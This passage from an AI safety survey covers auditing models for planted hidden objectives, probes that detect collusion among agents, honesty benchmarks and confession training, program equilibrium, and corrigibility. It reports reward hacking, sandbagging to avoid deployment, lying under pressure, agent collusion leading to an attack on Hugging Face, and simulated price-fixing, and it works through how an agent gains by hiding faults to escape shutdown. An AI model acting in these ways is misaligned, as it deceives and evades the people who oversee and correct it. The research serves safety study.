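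Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on new jailbreaks. Training the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original activation, so the SAE was apparently discarding useful information. The team cut back its basic research on SAEs and suggested that the field had overinvested in them.

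Other groups have found similar problems. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. The SAEs recovered only 9% of those features.

SAEs still have defenders, including the DeepMind team, which expected them to be useful for investigating mysterious failures. Harmful intent may not be a single concept inside the model, in which case an SAE could work properly and still fail the test. SAEs also helped the team notice that its harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as ending in brackets. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results on that kind of data-cleaning with simple methods.

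These are strong results against one tool, and the DeepMind experiment was also a clear success for probes. But people hoped SAEs would find things in a model that nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal, and probes can't do that.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues set up the best-known test of this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model a secret objective and challenged teams to find it. The objective was to do whatever the reward model would score highly, even when that was bad for the user. (A reward model is a separate model that grades answers during training.)

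Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who reused the model, describe how it acquired this objective in two stages. First, it trained on documents about an invented University of Oxford paper listing 52 things that all reward models supposedly prefer. These ranged from harmless preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, to harmful ones, such as avoiding advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor has to discover that the model is exploiting known errors in reward models, not just notice individual preferences such as the one for chocolate.

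Marks and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the objective. They also introduced a method that needs no access to activations, in which the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model may then reveal things it learned to hide when answering as an assistant. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) later adopted this method in *AuditBench*.

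Earlier successes at this task depended heavily on access to the training data, which contained the fake paper. One automated auditor succeeded with an SAE trained on that data but failed with one trained on other text. The SAE may therefore have helped mainly by finding incriminating documents. This is a serious limitation, because a real hidden goal might not come from any identifiable set of documents.

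In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an automated auditor a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes a model's activations in text, but no training data. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found phrases like "known reward model biases" in the NLA's descriptions of the model's activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

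That is an advance, but the auditor still missed the objective in at least 85% of its attempts. The result also depended on which layer the researchers examined, since descriptions from NLAs trained on a later layer didn't include reward models. NLA descriptions can also be wrong, sometimes including details that aren't in the text the model is reading, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that this advice is sound for claims about the text, where it is least needed because anyone can check them by reading the text. Auditors need claims about the model's reasoning, which are much harder to check.

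Auditors do better when a model isn't hiding anything. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic openly. A human working with an automated auditor caught all three and flagged neither of two harmless models.

It is less clear that examining a model's internals reveals more than questioning it cleverly. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and had an AI investigator make ten guesses about each. With ordinary chat, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool, which did not use the model's internals, raised this to 58.0% by having a second AI write many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text. Tools that read or altered activations raised success on the easiest models from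 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but SAEs added little on any kind of model.

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) found something similar for models sabotaged on one task. A method that used only the models' output probabilities ranked the sabotaged task in its top three for 66 of 108 models. With the same prompts, methods that used internal signals did so for at most 29. They did better only when the auditor could compare the suspect model with clean models that had been through similar training, which a real auditor may not have.

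All these tests use flaws that researchers planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that nobody knows whether tools that help find planted behaviours will help find ones that arise naturally.

### What inspection is worth with one dominant system

In a unipolar scenario, interpretability does well on two of the three questions. It addresses the cause of harm, because the danger is a bad goal inside one system. Only one developer has to adopt it, and that developer already has the weights and the training data. Inspection may also provide the main evidence available, because good behaviour would prove little. A capable system with a bad goal might behave perfectly until nobody can correct it, especially if it can tell when it is being tested.

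The main doubt is whether the method works well enough. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its system has a hidden goal, and runs an audit that would find such a goal 13% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the developer's estimate should fall only to about 18%. If the audit would find such a goal 90% of the time, the same result should lower the estimate to about 2%.

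Running the weak audit 20 times would find the goal about 94% of the time, but only if the runs failed independently. Repeated runs with the same tool probably miss the same things. The developer also has to act on what the audit finds, which could mean delaying a system that would put it ahead of everyone else.

### What it is worth with many

Adoption of interpretability tools becomes a problem when there are several powerful systems. A developer can inspect its own system, but its rivals can't know whether it did so honestly. They could check if they had the weights, but they could then also copy the model, so developers of closed models have a strong reason to refuse. Open-weight models are easier to inspect, but anyone who downloads one can retrain it, so the version in use may not be the one that was inspected.

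Interpretability also helps less when harm comes from the interaction between agents. If two aligned agents defect in a prisoner's dilemma, neither has a hidden goal, and a perfect description of either network would show a system working faithfully for its principal.

Collusion is an exception because, although it is a harm between agents, it may leave traces inside each of them. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) recounts an incident from July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents in an isolated test at OpenAI found an unmonitored message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

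Rose and colleagues trained their probes to detect this kind of coordination. In their basic set-up, four agents sit on a committee and vote. In half of the runs, some of them first agree in a private channel to steer the vote. The probe gives each agent a score, and the researchers tried five ways of combining the scores, none of which was best in all cases. One is to take the highest score, which works if a single agent stands out. Another is to subtract the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, which works if the agents split into two groups.

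The measure of success was the chance that a colluding run scores higher than an honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes reached 1.00 on committees in subject areas they hadn't seen. In a later test, a blackjack game, one agent counted cards and signaled the count to a partner through innocent-looking table talk. The best method scored at least 0.99 on every model. Claude Sonnet, reading only the conversation, caught 11 of 20 colluding games even after seeing examples.

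The probes did much worse on other kinds of teamwork, such as agents reviewing each other's code. When the alarm was set to go off in 1% of honest runs, the best method caught only 38% of colluding runs. If a company monitored 10,000 conversations and 20 involved collusion, it would get about 8 correct alarms and 100 false ones.

The five methods also did poorly when nobody had told the agents to collude. In one experiment, a software bug prevented pairs of agents from properly checking each other's work, but in 229 of 480 rounds at least one agent approved the other's work anyway. Only two of those cases showed up in what the agents wrote. Three of the methods did no better than chance, and the best scored 0.73. The agents may have just judged badly rather than colluded.

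Molinari and Bettineschi's method needs no labelled examples. It translates each agent's activations into a list of words the model is disposed to produce, then looks for words that two agents share with each other more than with the rest of the group. Before replying, 86 of 100 colluding agents had words related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse on their lists, compared with 33 when the same agents had honest instructions. In the blackjack game, the researchers swapped the internal directions for "hot" and "negative", two of the possible signals. The receiving agent then read 57% of negative hands as hot, up from 2%, so these internal words seem to affect its behaviour.

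This method scored 0.92 on the committee runs, compared with 0.99 for probes. Its score fell to 0.52 when agents had different roles, because honest agents with related jobs also share words. The method also requires every agent to be a copy of the same model.

Both methods need the activations of every agent, which a company has for its own fleet but not for anyone else's, so this work is a poor fit for a world of rival developers. For now, it is most useful to a single controller with many agents, as OpenAI was in July. Rivals could perhaps run probes on their own agents and share only the scores, but they would have to trust each other's scores and work out how to compare them across different models.

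### Programs that read each other's code

Interpretability might be worth more with many AI systems than with one if rivals could inspect each other's systems. Treaties often fail because neither side can tell whether the other will keep its word. AI systems are unusual because someone could, in principle, examine their internals to check whether they will keep theirs.

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied an idealised version of this in 2004. Two people each write a program to play a game for them, and each program receives the other's source code before choosing its move. Tennenholtz called the pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither person could do better by changing only their own program.

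In this example of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays each player 1. Both players submit the same program: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." The two texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the texts no longer match and the other program defects, so the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player has a reason to switch, so cooperation is stable without an enforcer or a second round.

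Letting programs read each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If both players submit programs that always defect, neither can gain by switching programs, so this is also an equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes more generally that any pair of moves that is an equilibrium in the original game remains one when the players submit programs that always make those moves.

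The matching program is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one developer writes it in C++ and the other in Python, the two programs defect against each other. One alternative is to simulate the other player. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, but the chain always ends, after about 20 steps on average when ε = 0.05. With three players, each simulation has to run two more, so the number of simulations can grow without end, which suggests the method would work poorly in a world with dozens of AI systems.

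### When openness makes things worse

A program can also try to prove what its opponent will do. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, compare two programs of this kind:

- CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect.
- DUPOC defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate.

If they can search through long enough proofs, two CUPODs defect against each other and two DUPOCs cooperate, even though CUPOD looks friendlier. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and academics about the DUPOC case, and around 95% got it wrong.

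Löb's theorem, a result in logic, explains this. Consider the statement "both DUPOCs cooperate". If it had a short proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, making the statement true. So one can prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, whenever one can prove this about a statement, one can also prove the statement itself. A proof therefore exists, both DUPOCs find it, and they cooperate. The same argument, with "defect" in place of "cooperate", shows that two CUPODs defect.

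If the CUPODs could search only very short proofs, they would find no proof of defection and would cooperate. Their ability to understand each other leads them to defect. Critch and colleagues think something similar could happen to institutions that get along mainly because they can't see each other's inner workings. Before opening up, such institutions should adopt a policy of cooperating once they know the other side will.

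Openness can also make threats believable. Suppose state B demands a territory worth 10 to state A and threatens a war in which each side would lose 20. If A refuses, B would only lose by attacking, so A can reasonably assume the threat is a bluff. But if B hands the decision to a program that attacks after any refusal, and A can read the code, A loses 10 by giving in and 20 by refusing, so it gives in. If A has already published a program that never gives in, the result is a war that neither side wanted.

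### How far neural networks are from this ideal

A large neural network has billions of weights, which are much harder to read than a short program, and nobody knows how to prove from them that the model will cooperate. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), only one published study at the time had applied machine learning to program equilibrium. That study used simple games and programs with only a few learnable parameters.

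A computer can confirm in seconds that two copies of a model are identical, as Tennenholtz's matching test requires, but a model's behaviour also depends on its instructions and tools. Two copies that negotiate for rival companies have different instructions, so each side would also have to reveal its instructions and prove that the system it showed is the one it is running.

Imperfect inspection can still be useful. Suppose A inspects B's system before a prisoner's dilemma and cooperates only if the inspection labels it cooperative. The inspection is right with probability q. If B's system cooperates, B gets 3 when the inspection is right and 0 when it is wrong, or 3q on average. If it defects, B gets 1 when the inspection is right and 5 when it is wrong, or 5 − 4q on average. Cooperating is at least as good for B when q ≥ 5/7, or about 71%. But if defecting against a cooperator could give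 B a decisive advantage worth 100 instead of 5, the inspection would have to be right about 98% of the time. The auditor with an NLA found a planted objective in at most 15% of its attempts, even though it had full access to the model and the model wasn't built by a rival trying to fool it.

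## Training models to be honest

Someone who can't read a system's goals from its activations could ask the system what its goals are. The answers are useful only if the system is honest, meaning that it doesn't assert what it believes to be false. Probes can serve as lie detectors, but systems that don't lie would be better.

### Honesty and accuracy

Suppose a garage uses a model to answer questions about its used cars. The records give one car's mileage as 60,000, a typing error for 90,000. If the model tells a buyer 60,000, it is honest but inaccurate. If the records correctly say 90,000 and the model still tells the buyer 60,000 because the garage has asked it to sell the car, it is lying despite having an accurate belief. Better records would prevent the inaccurate answer but wouldn't stop the model from lying.

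*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending the listener to accept it as true. People disagree about whether language models have beliefs, so in place of a belief the benchmark uses the answer a model gives consistently when nothing is pushing it to lie. Ren and colleagues complain that developers often present tests of accuracy as tests of honesty. A model that knows more gets fewer facts wrong, so it looks more honest on such a test even if it lies just as often.

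### What MASK measures

MASK has 1,500 examples, 500 of them private so that researchers can tell if developers have tuned their models to the public ones. Each example centres on a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

1. The model receives a pressure prompt, written by a person, that gives it a reason to say something false. It might have to draft a press statement for an organisation with something to hide.
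2. The researchers ask the model about the same proposition neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no propositions, they also ask two related questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief.
3. A second model works out what each reply says about the proposition. A program then compares the statement made under pressure with the belief, which measures honesty, and the belief with the truth, which measures accuracy.

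Ren and colleagues tested 30 models for honesty. Grok 2 lied in 63% of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), so developers shouldn't expect models to become more honest just because they become more capable. The researchers' hand labels for 150 examples matched the automatic verdicts 86.4% of the time, which is good enough to separate Grok 2 from Claude but not to rank models a few points apart.

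Scores have risen a lot since then. The top score on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses the private examples, is 96.28%, while Llama 3.3 70B scores 51.93%. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of one of Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models), Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.3%.

These scores overstate how often models tell the truth. The honesty score is the share of examples in which the model did not lie, so it includes evasive replies and examples where the model had no clear belief. Scale Labs puts these at about 25% to 35% of responses, depending on the model. A model that scores 96% may therefore have told the truth in only 61% to 71% of cases. MASK also does not measure lies of omission.

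Progress can also reverse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that the model scored lower on MASK than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 was more willing to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids when a system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) steered it toward such claims. In its reasoning, it identified the claims as false but treated the requests as "low-harm".

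Fairly simple interventions can raise the score. Telling Llama-2-7B to be honest and truthful raised its score by 12.2%. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) altered the activations of Llama-3.3-70B as it generated text, which raised its score from 53.6% to 81.2%, though the gains were smaller for requests to make up statistics. A developer could also penalise lies during training. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes using a language model to judge how bad a behaviour is and reducing the reward accordingly. However, such a penalty applies only to the lies the judge detects, so a model can avoid it by telling lies that are harder to detect instead of by lying less.

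### Confessions

OpenAI has tried to get around this problem by rewarding models for admitting what they did. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the method, which OpenAI tested on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers a user, a system message prompts it to write a confession, which is a report that lists every instruction the answer should have followed, analyses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

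The answer's reward depends on the usual mixture of correctness, style, helpfulness and safety. A different reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the answer's reward. If the model passes the tests for a programming task by cheating, it keeps the reward for passing and gets additional reward for admitting that it cheated.

But a model that can fool the tests might also fool the judge of its confession. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why they expect it to tell the truth. Suppose that on a hard programming task, a genuine attempt passes the tests 10% of the time and a cheat passes 50% of the time. Cheating has the higher expected reward. Now suppose that falsely denying the cheat also works 50% of the time. An honest admission can point to the exact line of code that fools the tests, which is easy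 to check. If the judge accepts such admissions more than 50% of the time, honesty has the higher expected reward. In general, confessing pays if

chance that the judge accepts a true admission > chance that it believes a false denial.

OpenAI tested this with a deliberately weak judge. In one task, the model had to write a letter that alternated between sentences of 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whether or not the number was right. During training, the judge got worse at spotting answers that broke instructions. The same weak judge graded the model's confessions, but they became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its failures.

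Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the probability that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess was 4.4% on average. This seems to be a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If so, the share of misbehaviour it failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved: about 9% if it misbehaved half the time, and 44% if it misbehaved a tenth of the time. OpenAI says that almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, for example when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake, which would make them failures of accuracy rather than honesty.

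One follow-up result is less reassuring. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. On most tests, the trained model was more likely to list its bad behaviour as a failure to meet an objective. But it appeared to get worse on a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. In this test, the model reads that its developers won't deploy it if it scores above 50%. It often admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it did so to avoid scoring above 50%. Barak and colleagues call most of these cases borderline. Still, a developer would most want to know the motive, because a model that gets answers wrong by accident needs very different treatment from one that does so to get deployed.

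They also point out that a model may answer honestly about everything in the report and never mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about. A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, is better suited to finding such problems. In many of their tests, a monitor that read confessions did worse than one that read the chain of thought, though some of those tests measured whether a hint had influenced the model, which confessions were not designed to reveal. But confessions work even when a model writes no chain of thought. Training a model to confess also requires no labels showing whether it misbehaved, so a developer can use ordinary tasks as well as safety tests. This matters because a model trained to confess only in safety tests might learn to confess only when it recognises one.

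Other research suggests that the training matters, and that asking for a report may not be enough. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) tested a self-report that a model wrote alongside its answer without any special training. The report repeated the answer's account of events and added no independent check. This was a single case study, and the model wrote the report and answer together, whereas a confession comes after the answer.

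Models can also confess to things they haven't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) questioned models about four kinds of behaviour that nobody had trained into them, such as inventing citations. Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed in 17.5% to 20% of cases, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two Qwen models. Where real misconduct is rare, false confessions at Llama's rate would far outnumber the true ones, as false alarms did with the collusion probes. OpenAI's reward could make this worse if the judge accepts admissions too easily, because models would then also be rewarded for confessing to everything.

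Confession training could also make a model worse at its normal work, because it changes the weights the model uses for that work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest persona in an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The developer switches the adapter off while the model answers and on when it reports.

### Honest answers from a dominant system

If the world's only powerful AI designed a new kind of power station that was too complicated for any engineer to check, the government in charge of the system could still ask it what was most likely to go wrong. If the system were honest, the government would learn about any flaw it had detected. Only one developer would have to use honesty training, and it would have a strong interest in getting truthful answers from its own system.

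It is less clear that the method would still work. In OpenAI's experiments, a judge could usually verify an admission once the model had pointed to the problem. For the power station, honesty would have to carry over from claims that people can check to claims that nobody can. *Split Personality Training* cites some evidence that it might: in earlier work, models trained to admit mistakes on simple factual questions also became more willing to admit to hidden objectives. However, those models had little to lose by admitting them. A system with ambitions of its own might lose its chance of achieving them if it told the truth, while lying in a confession would lose it only a small reward.

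Another problem is that a confession describes what a model has already done. OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. That is acceptable when the mistake can be corrected, as with a badly written letter, but a confession comes too late if a dominant system has just done something irreversible. To prevent such an action, the system's principal would have to ask about its plans in advance, understand the answers and be willing to act on them.

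### Honesty to principals and to third parties

When several powerful systems exist, it matters a great deal whom each system is honest with. Suppose Ana asks an AI agent to sell her van. She would accept €8,000, and the agent finds a buyer who would pay up to €10,000. The agent falsely tells the buyer that somebody else has offered €9,500, and sells the van for €9,600. It then tells Ana exactly what happened, including that it invented the rival offer. The agent was completely honest in its confession to Ana, its principal, but it cheated the buyer.

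An agent that is also honest with third parties would not invent the offer. It could still refuse to say how little Ana would accept, because honesty doesn't require it to reveal everything it knows. It also wouldn't have to believe what the buyer says. So an honest agent can still protect Ana's interests in some ways, but it can't bluff, and in this case the bluff was worth money to her.

A lie about a rival offer harms more than the buyer who hears it. Suppose one seller in five really has a rival offer. If every agent is honest, buyers can believe any agent that mentions a rival offer. If half the agents without a rival offer invent one, then 60% of sellers claim to have an offer, and only a third of those claims are true. Sensible buyers then trust all such claims less, which hurts sellers whose claims are true.

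Now replace the van with an arms treaty. Two rival states agree to limit their military AI, and each state's own AI system writes the reports that show it is complying. Honesty to principals does nothing for this treaty, since a system could give its own government the true figures and the other government false ones. If both systems were honest with outsiders and each side knew it, the reports could replace much of the spying and inspection that such treaties usually need. Under a single dominant system, there is no rival to make treaties with, so the most urgent need is for its principal to hear the truth. (The public would also like to hear it, of course.)

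Even if a government's AI system were completely honest, the government could cheat by giving it false figures to repeat. The system would be honest but inaccurate, like the model with the typing error in its car records. The other side would therefore need to know where the system got its information as well as whether it was lying.

Companies have good reasons to pay for honesty to principals and much weaker reasons to pay for honesty to anyone else. Some recent results fit this pattern. In a test of code summaries from the Claude Fable 5 system card, reported by a marketing agency's blog (Digital Applied, 2026), Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Programmers want an assistant that tells them truthfully whether the code works. Mythos 5.1 was also less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task, even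 as it became more willing to write falsehoods for whoever controlled the system prompt. MASK scores partly reflect honesty to people other than principals, because many of the examples involve instructions to mislead a customer or the public. Confessions are addressed to the developer, so good confessions are no evidence that a model will be honest with the other side in a negotiation.

*Lies We Can See* (2026) compared models' MASK honesty scores with their success in a hidden-traitor game played by several AI agents. Across 12 models, the scores did not significantly predict how often a model won as the traitor. GPT-5 had a high honesty score and was about average as the traitor. With so few models, the study could have missed a real relationship, and a model that deceives well in a game may not do so elsewhere. Still, anyone who wants to use MASK to choose trustworthy negotiators would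 need better evidence.

### What competition does to honesty

El and Zou (2025) ran the clearest experiment on this in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different personalities commented on each and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the version the audience preferred. In one variant of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

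The table gives the results for that version. The win rate is how often audiences preferred the trained model's message to the original model's, so 50% would mean no improvement. The last two columns show how often another model judged that a message misrepresented the product or contained disinformation.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | Deceptive before | Deceptive after |
|---|---|---|---|
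| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description never mentioned silicone. A post about a bombing put the death toll at 80, when the article said at least 78. Real people also seem to prefer the trained model's pitches. El and Zou showed human participants pairs of sales pitches by Llama, and the participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%).

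The headline figures make the effect sound larger than it is. The 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts amounts to about three more such posts in every hundred. Llama became more truthful on the same task while still gaining votes from the audience, so success doesn't always require deception. The experiment also compares messages with their sources without testing what the models believed, so changing 78 to 80 could be a careless mistake. Still, the study shows that training for approval can make a model's statements less reliable, which is bad for the audience whether or not the model is lying.

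The simulation also leaves out everything that might punish a seller for lying. For example, no customer receives the watch case and discovers that it isn't silicone. Honest sellers fare better in real markets than in this one, though how much better depends on the product.

*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Claude Fable 5 behaved in a simulated vending machine business, where it could email other agents. The model called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then fixed prices anyway, describing this to others as "market stabilization". In its private reasoning, it acknowledged what it was doing. It often seemed to know that no real customers would suffer, so it might behave better in a real business, but it might also mistake a real business for a simulation.

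### Making lies unprofitable

Dishonest agents gain an advantage over honest ones when their lies work and they suffer no consequences. Reputation can change that if the same parties keep meeting, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, except that a lie may go unnoticed. Suppose an honest deal earns an agent 1 and a dishonest one earns 1 + g. After each deal there is a probability p of another, and a lie has a probability q of discovery, after which nobody deals with the agent again. Lying every time is no better than being honest if

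q ≥ g(1 − p)/p.

If lying doubles the profit (g = 1) and p is 0.9, people need to catch only about 11% of lies, but if p is 0.5, they need to catch all of them. No detection rate is enough if a single lie could bring a decisive advantage.

AI changes how reputation works. A company could relaunch a disgraced agent under another name. On the other hand, copies of one model tend to behave alike, so if one copy lies, buyers learn something about all of them, but only if the copies have similar instructions.

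Liability helps when parties rarely meet, if a court can penalize the liar. If a lie gains €600 and victims can prove 2% of such lies, the penalty for each proven lie must be at least €30,000 to remove the expected profit. American law already prohibits deceptive sales practices, and El and Zou think it could cover the invented claim about silicone. The company that deployed the model would have to pay, so it would have a reason to want a model that is honest with customers. But no court can reliably make a powerful state pay for lying about its weapons.

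Verification works even between enemies if they can check the claim. Ana's buyer could ask to speak to the supposed rival, and a treaty partner could count missiles. Honest systems would be most valuable for claims about future intentions, which are much harder to verify.

### Shared standards

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) consider standards that would apply across many developers, because a single honest developer may lose business to less scrupulous ones. They mainly propose that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which they define roughly as false statements that a system should have been able to recognise as probably false. This standard is broader than a ban on lying and easier to enforce. To prove that the model selling the used car lied, an investigator would have to establish what it believed, but showing that the correct mileage was in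 its records might be enough to prove negligence. The standard would also partly close the loophole in the arms treaty, because a system that repeated its government's figures without making obvious checks would be at fault.

Voluntary standards have a poor record so far. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post from 2025, recounts how xAI set itself a limit of 50% dishonesty on MASK. A week later, the company announced a coding model with a rate of 71.9%. It argued that this was not a serious concern because it didn't expect people to use the model as a general assistant. Developers also run many of these tests themselves. xAI uses a modified version of MASK, which makes its results hard to compare with those of other companies. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports that the company corrected that model's MASK result within five days of publication.

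An outside body could run the same honesty tests on every developer's models and investigate complaints after release. Honesty would then put developers at less of a disadvantage, and buyers could insist on certified agents. But a body with the power to decide what AI systems may say is true could also become a censor, and states would be unlikely to accept a body run by a rival. A standard might be easier to agree on if it covered only checkable claims that a system makes about itself, the party it represents and the deal under discussion, and left out disputes about politics and history.

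## Corrigible systems, which accept correction and shutdown

An honest system can report its own faults, but that helps only if people can then fix it or switch it off. Corrigibility is a system's disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown by its principal. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists four requirements for such a system. It should tolerate or help with attempts to alter it or turn it off. It should not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. Any new system it builds should also be corrigible.

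Programmers can correct ordinary software by stopping the program and editing it. This gets harder once a system can anticipate the edit. An agent that cares only about one goal will usually expect to achieve less of that goal if somebody replaces the goal with another, even if the agent knows that its programmers meant to give it the other goal.

### Why a reward for shutting down doesn't work

Suppose a robot sorts parcels and cares only about its score. It scores 100 for working all day, but there is a 40% chance that the manager will press a button to shut it down. If so, it scores s, a number chosen by the programmers. The robot has a fault that it could hide from the manager. Hiding it would take time, so the robot would score only 95 for the day, but the chance of shutdown would fall to 10%. Its expected scores are:

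- leaving the fault visible: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4s = 60 + 0.4s
- hiding the fault: 0.9 × 95 + 0.1s = 85.5 + 0.1s

Hiding scores higher whenever s is below 85. The programmers could raise s, but setting it too high gives the robot a reason to seek shutdown. If the robot can also fake a worse fault, for the same 5-point penalty, and raise the chance of shutdown to 70%, faking scores higher whenever s is above 105. A robot that scores 200 for shutting down would break things to get somebody to press the button.

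So s must be between 85 and 105. If hiding and faking each lose the system only 1 point, the safe range shrinks to between 97 and 101, and if they lose it nothing, s must be exactly 100. Soares and colleagues prove the general version of this. More capable systems would probably lose fewer points through manipulation, which would make their safe range narrower. The right value also changes with the situation. If a second lorry arrives and a full day's work is now worth 200, an s of 100 is far too low.

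The programmers could instead subtract points for deception. The agent would still have a reason to look for tricks that the penalty misses, as it would with a penalty for lies during training. Soares and colleagues compare this to adding a refrigerating element to fix a toaster that burns bread.

### Compensating the agent for shutdown

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined guarding an AI with explosives and a person ready to detonate them. The AI could try to take control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to what the person does, so that it has no reason to try.

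In the version that Soares and colleagues examine, the agent gets its normal score if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it gets a score for shutting down properly plus a correction:

correction = expected normal score if nobody presses − expected shutdown score if somebody does.

The correction updates itself, so the agent always expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button. The parcel robot now expects 100 if it leaves the fault visible and 95 if it hides the fault, so it leaves the fault visible. It also shuts down properly when told to.

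This proposal fails in two ways. First, the agent has no reason to make sure that anything else shuts down. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines obey the stop button would take a little extra work, and the agent won't do it, because the correction compensates it for whatever it loses in the shutdown case.

The second failure is that the agent can gain by causing its own shutdown after a bad outcome. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected score given no press would be 10. The correction would give the agent that same score after tails, so it would expect 10 overall and build the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its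 button might instead commit to doing something destructive after a bad outcome, so that people would shut it down.

Soares and colleagues think that a different way of reasoning about counterfactuals might fix the second failure, but that the first is harder to fix. They also point out that nobody has a good definition of shutting down. For example, an agent halfway through constructing a building could endanger people nearby if all its machines stopped at once.

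### Agents that don't care how long they run

Any small improvement to one of two options ends an agent's indifference between them. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes a lack of preference that survives such improvements. For example, a person might pick at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still pick at random between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, while always choosing mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. Philosophers call such preferences incomplete, and the theorems that make the shutdown problem look hard assume complete preferences.

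Thornley's agent has preferences only between possible lives of the same length. It might prefer more paperclips to fewer among one-step lives, and likewise among two-step lives, but it has no preference between any one-step life and any two-step life, however many paperclips each contains.

In Thornley's main example, people want to shut down an agent whose only goal is paperclips. Resisting would mean giving up one paperclip but would make the agent much more likely to keep running for longer.

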